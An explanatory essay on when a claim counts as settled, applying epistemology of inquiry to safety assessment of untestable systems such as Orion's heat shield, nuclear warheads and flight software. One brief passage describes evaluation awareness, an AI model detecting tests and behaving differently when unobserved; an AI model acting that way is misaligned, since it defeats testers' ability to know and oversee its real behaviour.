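# When a claim counts as settled, and how to assess safety claims about systems that cannot be tested

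## What it means to settle a claim, and why some systems cannot be tested

Settling a question means adopting an answer and ending the investigation. People who later doubt the answer can usually look again. But engineers, regulators and scientists sometimes have to give a verdict when they cannot, because the failure they fear is too rare to turn up in any test, the law forbids the test, or the system will run only once. Work in two fields is relevant to such cases. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, study when an inquirer may close a question. Safety engineers have developed methods for judging a system from whatever evidence they can still get.

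NASA faced a decision of this kind before it sent four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026. The Orion capsule had returned from the previous, uncrewed flight, Artemis I, in December 2022 with chunks missing from its heat shield. The shield is made of Avcoat, which should char and wear away evenly as the capsule falls through the atmosphere, but on Artemis I it cracked. NASA traced the cracks to trapped gas. Orion had made a "skip" entry, dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and coming down again. Between the dips, heat stored in the Avcoat kept producing gas, and the material was not porous enough to vent it. Engineers had tried to reproduce the skip on the ground before the flight, but they missed the problem because they tested at much higher heating rates than the capsule later met. Those rates produced a porous char that let the gas escape, so the tests did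 not show the cracking that the milder heating of the real flight caused.

When NASA learned this, Artemis II's shield was already on its capsule, and it was less permeable than the one that had cracked, as the journalist Swapna Krishna reported in *Artemis II's last test* (2026). The shield had no backup. Engineers ran 121 thermal tests after Artemis I, some of them on full-size blocks of Avcoat, but a critic writing in The Space Review pointed out that nobody can test a whole shield at full scale on Earth. A flight test would have required another mission, and replacing the shield would have caused a long delay. NASA kept the shield and changed the route home to use a shorter skip, which would heat the Avcoat less.

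Two former astronauts reviewed the investigation in January 2026 and reached different conclusions. Charles Camarda, a heat shield specialist, argued that NASA did not understand the root cause because it had no validated analysis that combined all the physics. Danny Olivas agreed that the physics was incomplete but accepted the decision because NASA had analysed the worst case and found that even if an entire block of Avcoat came off, the carbon-fibre backshell would hold and the crew would get home. The capsule splashed down safely on April 10. NASA (2026) reported far less char loss than on Artemis I, in line with the ground tests.

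### Four senses of "settled"

People who call a claim settled may mean that it is true, that somebody has made up their mind about it, that a community no longer argues about it, or that it is safe enough to act on. A claim can be settled in one of these senses but not in another, as the heat shield example shows.

The claim that the shield would protect the crew was true or false regardless of what anyone believed, and the landing showed that it was true. The landing was much weaker evidence that the risk had been acceptably small, because a shield with a one-in-twenty chance of failing would still bring its crew home nineteen times out of twenty. The condition of the recovered shield is better evidence than the crew's survival, because NASA had predicted that the gentler entry would cause some char loss, but less than before. Even so, the shield's condition supports NASA's account of what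 caused the char loss more than it supports any particular figure for the risk.

For an individual, settling a question happens in the mind. The philosopher Jane Friedman, in *Zetetic Epistemology* (2020), describes an inquiry as a timeline in which a person becomes curious about a question, later starts working on it, and finally settles it. Friedman adds that a person can settle a question by coming to believe a false answer. So Olivas had settled whether the shield was fit to fly, and would have settled it even if the shield had failed. Inquiries can also end with the question unsettled, through boredom, interruption or death. A question is therefore still open if testing was abandoned because money or access ran out.

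Someone who has settled a question for herself may still have reason to check again. Haziza's *Norms of Inquiry* defines inquiry as the pursuit of an answer to a question and reviews a dispute about double-checking. Ann knows that she locked her door but goes back to make sure. On one view she is irrational, because knowing the answer means treating the question as closed. On another she is reasonably seeking something stronger than the knowledge she has. A question is *properly* settled when the inquirer has closed it in a way that meets the standard it calls for, so that no further inquiry is needed, but philosophers disagree about what that standard is.

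A community treats a claim as settled when its members rely on it in further work and no longer spend effort on challenging it, so a claim can be settled in one community but not in another. NASA's teams agreed unanimously that they could justify flying with the existing heat shield. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former flight director, spent three months reviewing the investigation and endorsed its findings on the technical cause of the cracking. That is a narrower question than whether the next flight would be safe, which people outside the agency continued to debate. One critic quoted in Scientific American said that NASA already knew how to remove the added risk, because Artemis III was getting a different shield, and had chosen not to wait for it.

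Whether a claim is settled enough to act on depends on the stakes of the decision. NASA flew, but still planned to cut samples from the recovered shield and X-ray it. American law takes a similar approach to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the heads of the three national security laboratories and the commander of U.S. Strategic Command to assess, each year, every type of warhead for which they are responsible. They must say whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem, and list tests that are not necessary but might have value. An official can therefore vouch for a warhead while acknowledging that there is more to learn about it.

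### Confidence, updating and independent evidence

Artemis II would re-enter the atmosphere only once, so a statement such as "the shield is 95 percent likely to hold" expresses a degree of confidence, not how often that flight succeeds. Probability in this sense, often called subjective probability, runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and two careful people can assign different probabilities to the same claim. It differs from a failure rate, which is a fact about how often a system fails over many uses.

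The computer scientist John Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), uses both ideas when he reasons about aircraft software. Reviewers have some degree of confidence that a program contains no faults. If it does contain one, it will fail at some rate per flight. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that the reviewers start out 90 percent confident that the program is free of faults, and believe that a faulty version would fail on average once in 1,000 flights. The 90 percent is their *prior* probability, the confidence they hold before the new evidence comes in. Then 1,000 flights go by without a failure. A fault-free program would be certain to produce that record. A faulty one would produce it about 37 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, weighs the two possibilities against each other:

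$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.37} \approx 0.96$$

The clean record of 1,000 flights raises the reviewers' confidence from 90 percent to 96 percent. But if a faulty version would fail only once in a million flights, it would get through 1,000 flights 99.9 percent of the time, almost as reliably as a perfect program. The same record would then raise their confidence only from 90 percent to about 90.01 percent. Evidence raises confidence in a claim only to the extent that the evidence would have been less likely if the claim were false.

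When tests provide little evidence, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which has to come from analysis of the design, experience with similar systems, or the judgement of reviewers. Rushby remarks that a prior for the failure rate of faulty software is hard to obtain and justify. Disagreements like the one between Camarda and Olivas are hard to resolve for a related reason. Both had studied the same investigation, but they differed over how much an incomplete physical model should count against it.

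Several pieces of evidence can support a claim more strongly than one, provided they are *independent*, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. If two independent inspections each miss a given flaw one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. If both rely on the same faulty gauge, they may miss it together one time in ten, in which case the second inspection adds nothing. NASA had largely independent evidence for its explanation of the cracking. Engineers reproduced the cracks in a ground facility, and they also found that patches of the Artemis I shield known before launch to be permeable had not cracked.

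The weapons laboratories try to build independence into their yearly assessments. According to Sandia Lab News (2025), three independent teams make their own assessments to check for anything Sandia National Laboratories has missed. In *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018), Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, described a "red team" of challengers drawn from all three laboratories. The law also allows for teams from a rival laboratory to run their own calculations and experiments. Because those teams work from the same records of past underground tests as everyone else, they protect well against one group's mistaken reasoning but poorly against a mistake in the records.

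### Why a system cannot be tested or run again

Together, four systems face most of the obstacles to testing. Flight-control software turns commands from a pilot or autopilot into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces. An ageing nuclear warhead has to work after decades in storage, although nobody has exploded one of its type since 1992. A particle accelerator collides particles at nearly the speed of light, and critics have asked whether the collisions could cause a disaster. An AI model is a program trained on large amounts of data, and its developers learn much of what it will do only by trying it out.

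The most common obstacle is that *the failure is too rare*. Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type, which Rushby puts at 100 million to a billion flights. No test programme includes nearly that many. The physicist Alvin Weinberg pointed out in *Science and Its Limits* that showing with 95 percent confidence whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations in mice would require examining many millions of them. He called such questions *trans-scientific*, meaning that they can be put to science but science cannot in practice answer them.

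Sometimes the test itself would be the catastrophe. If the fear is that an accelerator's collisions might destroy the Earth, the direct way to find out is to run the accelerator. Tall buildings are a milder case because, as *Certified Control* (2021) observes, each design is unique and nondestructive tests reveal little. Engineers therefore rely on a reasoned argument that the structure will withstand the forces they anticipate. Such an argument, backed by evidence, is called a *safety case*. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) gives a similar example from software, where some routines run only during a natural disaster and developers may be unable to create those conditions in-house.

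*Law and policy* prevent explosive tests of nuclear warheads. The United States conducted its 1,030th and most recent test, code-named Divider, on September 23, 1992. It has signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty but not ratified it. Such restrictions can be lifted. In March 2026 a State Department official declined to rule out full-scale underground explosions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. Two months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate committee that the reliability of the weapons did not require explosive testing, though the president might have other reasons to order a test. *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026) contains excerpts from the exchange. It was published by the office of Senator Jacky Rosen, who campaigns against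 resuming tests, but the excerpts include Wright's qualification.

*The event may happen only once.* Orion's heat shield works by burning away, so a full trial of the shield that protected the Artemis II crew would have used it up. Engineers could test other pieces of Avcoat, the shield's material, but they then had to argue that those pieces resembled the shield.

A long record of tests and safe use may not cover a system as it is now, because *it has changed since*. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 in cruise pitched nose-down for four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a preliminary notice from the French air accident bureau, BEA. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. AeroInside reported in *Jetblue A320 near Tampa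 on Oct 30th 2025* that the weakness affected one type of control computer when it ran software version L104, and that airlines had to replace that version with L103+. Safe flights with other versions were evidence about L104 only to the extent that the versions were alike in the relevant respect. A system's surroundings can also change. A new driver or plugin issued after a program's release may expose a fault that no earlier test could have found.

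A claim may also be untestable because *the system no longer exists*. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen put the median probability of a core melt in a light-water reactor, the common type, at 5 in 100,000 per year of operation. In 1979, after only about 700 reactor-years of operating light-water reactors, the core of the second reactor at Three Mile Island melted. By Rasmussen's estimate, the chance of a melt within that time was between 3 and 4 percent. Either something unlikely had happened or the estimate did not fit that reactor. Weinberg noted that the reactor differed from those in the study, which in retrospect could explain most of the discrepancy. Nobody can check by restoring the reactor to its condition before the accident and running it again.

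The last obstacle, and the one most particular to AI, is that *the system can tell a test from real use*. An AI model may detect signs in its input that it is being evaluated, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently when those signs are absent. Testers can run such a model cheaply, legally and as often as they like, but if every run contains the same signs, more runs will only show how the model behaves under test.

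## Choosing a standard for closing an inquiry

An assessor who cannot run the decisive test still has to decide when to stop examining the evidence she can get. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for stopping: she believes an answer, she knows it, her evidence justifies it, or nothing she could learn would overturn it. Each condition can work as a minimum, which she must meet before she closes the question, or as a maximum, which requires her to close the question once she meets it. Much of the disagreement is about whether a condition that works well as a minimum also works as a maximum.

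### Belief

Friedman (2017) argues in *Why Suspend Judging?* that inquiry involves a state of mind as well as actions. A detective and a rubbish collector might pick up the same objects at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring, because only she is trying to find out who committed the crime. Friedman argues that this state of mind always includes suspended judgment, a kind of committed neutrality about the answer. Someone who inquires into a question while believing an answer to it is therefore both committed to that answer and neutral about it. Friedman thinks people can be in this condition, just as they can hold contradictory beliefs, but she considers it a defect. On her view, then, people should not inquire into what they already believe.

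The way people talk gives this view some support. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, imagines someone saying that they know who won the 2016 presidential election but are curious about who won it, which is hard to make sense of. But the norm is a weak guide to when to stop inquiring, because it requires only consistency. Suppose an inspector believes on a hunch that a bridge is sound but keeps inspecting it. She could become consistent by ending the inspection or by giving up the belief, and the norm gives her no reason to prefer giving up the belief.

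### Knowledge

Even a true belief with good reasons behind it can be true by luck. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is running, when its hands happen to show the right time. The man has a true belief, and clocks are usually reliable, but he does not know what time it is. Philosophers call this a *Gettier case*, after Edmund Gettier, who used similar examples in 1963 to show that justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

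Kelp (2021) uses such cases in *Theory of Inquiry* to argue that only knowledge settles a question. In one, a man hires a private detective to find out whether a relative murdered his wife. His uncle makes a credible written confession, so the detective concludes that a relative did it. The uncle was protecting the real killer, a cousin. The detective's answer is true and well supported, yet Kelp argues that the client could insist that he finish the job under the original contract. If justified true belief were enough, the detective would already have done what he was hired to do.

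Kelp also describes a prison guard who has to find out whether any inmate has drugs. The guard finds white powder in one cell and gets a confession, then discovers that the powder is not a drug and the confession was false. A different inmate does have drugs, so the guard's original answer was true. Uncovering the mistake is still progress, and nobody can make progress towards an aim they have already reached. A third case, about a prize for settling a mathematical conjecture, is less persuasive. Kelp argues that a mathematician whose proof contains a subtle error should lose the prize to a rival with a sound one, even though the conjecture is true. But a prize committee can reasonably want a correct proof and not just a correct answer.

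Donald Davidson objected that truth cannot be the goal of inquiry, because people cannot see it as a target or recognise it when they reach it. The objection would also rule out knowledge as the goal, since nobody can know something false. Kelp replies that runners aim to complete a marathon though they can never be certain the course was the full distance. That answers Davidson, but the advice to stop once he knows still does not help the detective on the beach decide whether to stop, because he feels just as he would if he had solved the case.

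Under a stricter standard, a person would know something only if her evidence were so conclusive that further inquiry would be pointless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reports Jaakko Hintikka's objection to this standard. Drawing on Karl Popper's ideas, Hintikka argued that philosophers and scientists should always encourage inquiry, and so should not use a concept of knowledge that ends it. That advice is better suited to disciplines without deadlines than to regulators who have to make a decision.

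Rosa's *Rules for the Inquiring Mind* also makes knowledge the goal of inquiry. It adds that people should not inquire into questions whose answers they cannot know, a norm that matters for systems that cannot be tested. Someone who cannot know the answer has a reason to stop inquiring but no reason to adopt an answer, so the question stays unsettled for them. The norm is useful only to the extent that they have good grounds for thinking they cannot know the answer.

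### Justification

The man with the clock could not tell that he was unlucky, but he could have asked whether his evidence supported his belief. Richard Feldman's *The Ethics of Belief* (2000) makes this the test, holding that anyone who considers a claim should believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, whichever fits the evidence they have at the time. The rule is attractive because people can follow it using only that evidence.

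For the same reason, it is a poor rule for deciding when to stop. Falbo's *The Zetetic* describes Claudia, who gets all her nutrition news from a blog that promotes fashionable diets. She believes, correctly but on the blog's word alone, that coconut oil in her coffee is healthy. Claudia fails Feldman's test because the blog offers no substantial evidence. But if the blog had cited ten sound studies and left out ten with contrary findings, her evidence would support her belief, and she would pass the test without looking further.

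Martin's dissertation, *Justified closure of inquiry*, distinguishes stopping an inquiry from believing an answer. Closing an inquiry means deliberately ceasing to investigate and intending not to resume. Because this is an act, it needs the kind of justification that acts need. Someone may close a question if she has moral and evidential justification and is also justified in thinking that closing it serves her ends as well as anything else she could do. But Martin also allows closure on moral and practical grounds without evidential justification. For example, a rescue team may be right to stop asking which of two roads is faster and drive down one of them. The account therefore explains when stopping is reasonable better than it explains when a question is properly settled.

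Another reason Martin mentions for stopping is that an inquirer might justifiably worry that any counter-evidence she found later would mislead her. Whether that is a good reason depends on how counter-evidence affects a belief.

### Indefeasibility

A *defeater* is a claim that, if a person came to believe it, would remove her justification for a belief she already held. For the man looking at the clock, "the clock has stopped" is a defeater. It is true, though he has not heard it, and this suggests that knowledge requires *indefeasible* justification, which is justification that no truth would defeat.

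Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson, in *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief* (1969), showed that the requirement is too strict as it stands. A teacher sees a student he knows well, Tom Grabit, leave the library with a book hidden under his coat. Unknown to the teacher, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin, John, was in the library. If the teacher heard this, he would lose his justification. But Mrs Grabit is a compulsive liar and John does not exist. It seems absurd that her remarks could stop the teacher from knowing what he saw.

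Their remedy was to count a truth as a defeater only if the believer is justified in thinking it false. The man has good reason to think that his clock has not stopped, so the fact that it has stopped defeats his justification. The teacher has no view about what Mrs Grabit has been saying, so her remarks do not defeat his justification. The remedy gives the right results in these two cases, but it depends too much on what the teacher happens to think about Mrs Grabit. If he had good reason to believe that she had kept quiet, her lie would again defeat his justification.

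Another approach is to discount any defeater that some further fact would defeat, but this starts a regress. Mrs Grabit's statement undermines what the teacher saw, and her habit of lying undermines her statement. But perhaps she never lies about where her children are, and perhaps the birth register still lists only one child. Each new fact reverses the verdict, so an inquirer who has only some of the facts may stop at the wrong verdict. Only somebody who had all the relevant facts could be sure that none of them would reverse it again. In practice an inquirer has to accept a weaker standard, that neither she nor anyone reviewing her work can think of a defeater that still stands. Rushby applies this standard to engineering arguments.

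Lehrer and Paxson's defeaters are facts that the believer may never hear about. *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone* (Simpson 2024) defines two kinds tied more closely to the believer. A *mental state defeater* is already in her mind, like a reliable report that her sister is at home when she had some evidence that her sister was at the store. A *normative defeater* is something she ought to be aware of, even if she missed it. A driver too inattentive to notice a large flashing sign about fake barns has a normative defeater when he judges that the next building is a barn. Normative defeaters help with one-sided evidence like Claudia's, because an inquirer cannot protect her conclusion by failing to notice what a good inquirer would have noticed.

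### Truth as the limit of inquiry

The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce gave two accounts of where inquiry ends. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he held that inquiry begins with doubt and ends when belief replaces it. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) defines truth as the opinion on which everyone who investigates is fated to agree eventually. By that definition, no amount of further investigation would permanently overturn a true belief.

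Peirce acknowledged that some facts, such as the contents of lost ancient books, seem unrecoverable, but he argued that nobody is entitled to assume that enough investigation would fail to answer a meaningful question. Russell found Peirce's definition of truth puzzling. If "in the end" refers to time, then truth depends on the opinions of the last people alive, who will be occupied with survival. If it refers to what ideal investigators would believe, we cannot guess what people much cleverer than us would conclude. An assessor also has to stop on a particular date, and the definition gives her no way to tell how close she is to Peirce's limit.

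### Checking what one already knows

Friedman's *Checking Again* describes a person who turns off the stove after breakfast and then, on the way out, wonders whether it is off. The person looks at the dial, comes back to look again, feels the burner, phones a neighbour, and then worries that the neighbour is untrustworthy. This looks irrational, although nearly every check adds some evidence. Refusing ever to check would be no better, since patients hope that even a doctor who knows which arm to amputate will look at the chart.

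Friedman allows a person who knows that the stove is off to check again, but not indefinitely. On her view, each check requires suspending judgment again. Someone with moderately good evidence can reasonably either believe or suspend judgment, but strong enough evidence makes suspending judgment unreasonable. For example, a guest who has just been chatting with Joe on the sofa cannot reasonably claim to be agnostic about whether Joe is at the party. Past that point, another check involves an unjustified attitude, even if it would improve the evidence. Friedman doesn't specify how many checks it takes to reach that point, and thinks it may vary with the stakes. She tentatively suggests that people reach it when they are fully aware that they know the answer.

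Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, argues that a person can double-check without suspending judgment. The opposing argument is that double-checking is inquiry, inquiry requires suspended judgment, suspended judgment rules out belief, and knowledge requires belief, so nobody should double-check what she knows. Woodard denies that inquiry requires suspended judgment, because a person can believe that the stove is off while remaining open to finding out that she is wrong, and that is open enough for inquiry. People naturally say that they know they bought the tickets but are double-checking to be sure.

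People who already know something can also gain certainty from a further check, or confidence that new evidence is less likely to shake. Woodard describes scientists who already know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain structures called dense bodies. They look again with an electron microscope, which relies on a different physical process and so protects them against different errors. If she is right, inquiry need not stop at knowledge, but knowledge could still be its aim. Haziza (2023) argues in *Inquiring and Making Sure* that people can rationally pursue an aim they have already achieved, and that someone who double-checks is making sure that she has knowledge.

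Neither argument explains why a long series of checks becomes silly. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, explains this by the purpose of checking. A person cannot test a kitchen scale by trusting its own reading, but can test it against a second scale, even a less accurate one. Using the second scale makes the person's belief about the weight more *sensitive*, meaning that they would be less likely to go on holding it if it were false. Weatherson applies this to a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but looks at the notes before operating, in case she has misremembered the morning's consultation. A seventeenth look would protect her only against having misread the notes sixteen times, which is not worth guarding against. This gives an inquirer a more practical test than Friedman's, because before checking again she can try to name the error that the check would catch.

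Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that people ought to double-check whenever they acquire *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about the quality of their own reasoning. An engineer who learns that she did a calculation while feverish has such evidence. Weatherson thinks that disagreement with an equally competent colleague also gives someone a reason to double-check, by a different method. If she had already checked by a different method when she heard of the disagreement, she typically need not check again.

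### Kripke's dogmatism puzzle

People choose whether to check a claim, but they can also come across counter-evidence without looking for it. By 1972 Saul Kripke had found an argument that people should ignore any evidence against something they know. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out his steps. To adapt them to an example of Simpson's, suppose Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class.

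1. If Elena knows one thing, knows that it entails another, and concludes the other on that basis, then she knows the other.
2. That there is an exam entails that any evidence against it is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. Elena knows that there is an exam, and she knows step 2.
4. So, once she draws the conclusion, she knows that any evidence against the exam is misleading.
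5. If someone knows that a type of action leads to a result that she wants above all to avoid, she should resolve now not to act in that way.
6. Accepting evidence against the exam would cost Elena a true belief or give her a false one, which is what she most wants to avoid. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

Each step looks harmless, but if Elena follows the argument, she will ignore her reliable friend Bobbie's report that the exam is off.

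Gilbert Harman, who published a version of the puzzle in 1973, replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Elena knows now that any contrary report would be misleading. Once she hears Bobbie's report, she may no longer know that there is an exam. If she doesn't, she also no longer knows that the report is misleading, so she isn't justified in ignoring it. Kripke later answered that his argument was about a resolution made in advance. Elena would make it while she still knows there is an exam, so that she never ends up in the situation Harman describes.

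Simpson locates the mistake earlier, in step 4. Elena is aware, or ought to be, that she could not rationally dismiss certain reports, such as an announcement that the school had fired her teacher and cancelled his exams. That awareness defeats her grounds for believing that all contrary evidence is misleading. But step 4 seems to follow from the earlier steps, so anyone who denies it has to find fault with one of them. *Dogmatism repuzzled* (2010) concludes that the puzzle significantly challenges the principle in step 1. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead defends the puzzle's conclusion, for a person who cares above all about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

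Whichever diagnosis is right, Elena's resolution would be a bad policy for an assessor. She cannot reliably tell what she knows from what she only thinks she knows, so she would end up ignoring evidence about both. She also doesn't need the resolution in order to stop. Friedman points out that someone who has rightly finished checking the stove need not hang up when the building superintendent calls with news about it. Closing an inquiry means no longer looking for evidence, but a person can still respond to evidence that turns up. Martin's worry about misleading counter-evidence therefore justifies stopping only when the worry has specific grounds, such as a known campaign of forged reports.

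### Whether one standard fits every inquiry

Under the *Knowledge Rule*, someone who has taken up a question should close it if, and only if, she would then know the complete answer. Knowledge is therefore both the minimum and the maximum required. Willard-Kyle (2021), in *Surprising Suspensions*, argues against the maximum, because people should sometimes keep a question open even when they are in a position to know the answer. They may then achieve something better than bare knowledge, such as understanding. Keeping the question open also limits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

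Deciding when to close an inquiry is like deciding when to stop studying for an exam. A student has to pass, but how long she should study also depends on the grade she wants, so no rule such as "stop when you would get a B" holds for everyone. Similarly, a detective who has gone through nineteen of twenty boxes of evidence may have an excellent case that the suspect is innocent. If she made up her mind now, she would know that the suspect is innocent. But she wants to judge on all the evidence, so she keeps the question open until she has gone through the last box, and this does not seem wrong.

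A defender of the Knowledge Rule could say that the detective has already made up her mind and is only verifying it, or that she has moved on to a new question, whether she *knows* that the suspect is innocent. Some detectives may be like that, but this one is still curious about the suspect, not about her own state of mind. A harder problem is that the argument sets no limit on how high a standard an inquirer may aim for. Somebody who kicks the tyres of a parked car to check that it isn't a clever replica has surely aimed too high. If the detective is behaving reasonably, assessors have to decide what they need the answer for before they can say when to stop, and the harm that a mistake would do becomes relevant.

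### Epistemic or practical norms

If an inquirer's purposes help to set the standard, the standard may not belong to epistemology. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* ("zetetic" means related to inquiry), considers someone who spends an hour outside Grand Central Station counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore almost everything else she could learn there. A familiar epistemic norm permits her to form any belief for which she has excellent evidence. A norm of inquiry requires her to take the necessary means to answering her question, which rules out forming most of those beliefs while she counts. If both norms are epistemic, epistemology both permits and forbids her to form them. Friedman's solution, as Falbo describes it, is to treat all epistemic norms as norms of inquiry.

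Falbo questions whether having an epistemic goal is enough to give inquiry epistemic norms. Tooth-brushing aims at oral hygiene, but nobody thinks it has special hygiene norms. The proposal also risks creating far too many norms. A hungry student stuck on a logic problem would make better progress after eating a sandwich, but that should not make eating one an epistemic requirement.

David Thorstad goes further, arguing in a Syndicate symposium on his book *Inquiry Under Bounds* that beliefs have epistemic norms but we lack good reason to think inquiry has its own. On his view, whether to keep inquiring depends on everything of value at stake, including knowledge and understanding. Alexandra Peláez objects that an inquiry into a conspiracy theory might be a waste of time and still be a good or bad inquiry, depending on how well the inquirer weighs sources and counter-evidence. Thorstad replies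 that an activity can have its own standards without those standards being epistemic. Peláez also uses the example of someone choosing a cereal, whose inquiry should stick to what is relevant, but philosophers do not usually regard the norms of such practical choices as epistemic.

If Thorstad is right, a shortage of money or time can be a good reason for an assessor to stop investigating, even though it leaves the question open.

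### One case under each standard

Suppose that a space capsule uses ten explosive bolts to release its parachute cover. A bolt can fire only once, so nobody can test the ones on the capsule. The manufacturer made forty bolts in one batch and fired thirty of them, all of which worked. X-rays of the remaining ten, now on the capsule, show no flaws. The assessor already believes that these ten will fire, and she has not opened the folder of factory records.

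Under Friedman's norm against inquiring into what one believes, she should either leave the folder shut or suspend judgment before opening it, and the norm does not favour either option.

The knowledge standard requires her to do more. A clerk may have mixed up the crates, so that the thirty bolts that fired came from another batch and the ten on the capsule happen to be good anyway. She would then be right by luck, like the man with the stopped clock, and by Kelp's account her signature would not have settled the question. She cannot detect such a mix-up from her desk, but she can check where luck could have affected her evidence, starting with the labels on the crates.

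Feldman's test concerns only the evidence she has. Thirty successes and ten clean X-rays support some degree of confidence that the bolts will fire, and she may hold that confidence without opening the folder. Closing the inquiry, in Martin's sense, also requires that stopping now serve her ends as well as reading the folder would. She could hardly claim that it does, since the folder would take an hour to read and a crew's lives depend on the bolts.

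If she wants her answer to be indefeasible, she first asks what could overturn it. In the folder she finds a memo from a storekeeper who says that somebody switched the crates, which defeats her justification. A later memo shows that he was looking at a different shipment, which defeats his claim. She then considers faults that the X-rays would miss. X-rays show metal well but explosive poorly, so repeating them would add little. Neutron radiography shows the explosive and would catch different errors. If those images are clean, and neither she nor her reviewers can name another claim that would change the answer, she may close the question. She should still read any warning about the batch that arrives after she signs.

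Suppose a fire had destroyed the folder and no laboratory could examine the explosive. If the surviving evidence could not give her knowledge, then under Rosa's norm she should stop inquiring. But she would have no answer that met the knowledge standard, so her report should record the question as open and leave the people responsible for the launch to decide on that basis.

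## Judging whether a scientific community has settled a claim

The assessor of the explosive bolts assumed, without testing it herself, that neutrons show explosive better than X-rays do. People accept many such claims because the relevant scientists agree about them. An outsider who relies on that agreement has to judge whether the scientists actually agree, and how likely they would be to agree if the claim were false.

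### Agreement as evidence

The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *Why Trust Science?* (2019) that science is trustworthy because scientists criticize one another's work. Individual scientists make mistakes, but others look for faults in a claim and try to repeat the work before the community accepts it. Their agreement carries weight because the claim has survived that scrutiny. The scrutiny works better when the critics differ in background and outlook, since people who share an assumption seldom notice it. Oreskes thinks outsiders should trust science, but she does not regard its results as permanent.

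The philosopher Peter Vickers thinks that some of them are. In his book *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, he argues that certain claims will last as long as science does, and that an outsider can pick them out. Vickers, in *Is a fact always true?*, gives two conditions:

1. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists are willing to state the claim without hedging, and would call it an "established scientific fact" if someone asked.
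2. The relevant community is large and international, and includes a substantial diversity of perspectives.

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) advises outsiders to look only at the state of scientific opinion and not to analyse the evidence themselves. Alai explains in *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* that Vickers gives this advice because the evidence is too vast, and spans too many disciplines, for any individual scientist to master. Vickers also says that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met both conditions.

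The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a claim that doesn't meet them may still be true. Many safety claims won't meet them because few people have studied the system. For example, NASA's teams agreed unanimously about the Artemis II heat shield, but they were not a large international community.

An outsider also has to check exactly what the scientists agree on. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers defends narrow statements such as "smoking causes cancer", which would stay true even if scientists revised their account of how smoking causes it. Agreement that smoking causes cancer is no evidence for any particular account of how it does so.

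It is difficult to find out whether agreement exceeds 95 percent. Vickers suggests checking whether experts still debate the claim at the field's main conferences, because they do not debate what they regard as beyond reasonable doubt. He also wants an institute that would survey scientists on particular statements. Coda Story reported that an early trial failed because its question, about the colour of grass, was too open-ended. Some academics argued that grass has an objective colour and others that only light of certain wavelengths exists, so the answers were almost useless for measuring agreement.

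### Reading agreement from citations

The sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, developed a way to measure agreement without asking experts anything. They treated the papers on a question as a network, in which each citation links two papers. If researchers are split into camps, they will mostly cite their own side. A standard score called *modularity* expresses how strongly a network divides into groups:

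$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{L} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the total number of citations and $L_c$ is the number that link two papers within group $c$. Each citation has two ends, and $d_c$ is the number of ends that fall in group $c$. The squared term is the share of citations that would fall inside the group if papers cited each other at random.

Suppose a literature contains 100 citations and two equal camps. If neither camp ever cites the other, each has 50 internal citations, and $Q = 2 \times (0.5 - 0.25) = 0.5$. If half the citations cross between the camps, each has 25 internal citations, and $Q = 2 \times (0.25 - 0.25) = 0$. In the second case, knowing a paper's camp does not help a reader predict which papers it cites.

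Shwed and Bearman found that these divisions matter less to the structure of the network as consensus forms. Repeating the measurement for successive periods can therefore help estimate when scientists came to agree on a contested claim. Their cases included the claims that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, both of which scientists now accept.

*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, by Shwed and Bearman, describes different paths to scientific agreement. Research on smoking in the 1950s was cyclical, returning repeatedly to the same questions. Climate research followed a spiral, in which answers quickly led to new questions in new areas. Research on autism and vaccines stayed flat while scientists responded to irrelevant criticism from outside. Continued publication on a question is therefore weak evidence that scientists are still divided about it.

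*Detecting Communities through Network Data* (Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, 2012) objected that the method treats every citation as a positive tie and a lack of citations as disagreement. Scientists also cite papers to attack them, so the method could count a dispute as agreement. It could also count two groups as disagreeing when they ignore each other only because they study different things. Even a perfect measure of agreement would show only that a community had stopped arguing, and communities have stopped arguing about false claims.

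### Overturned theories and alternatives nobody considered

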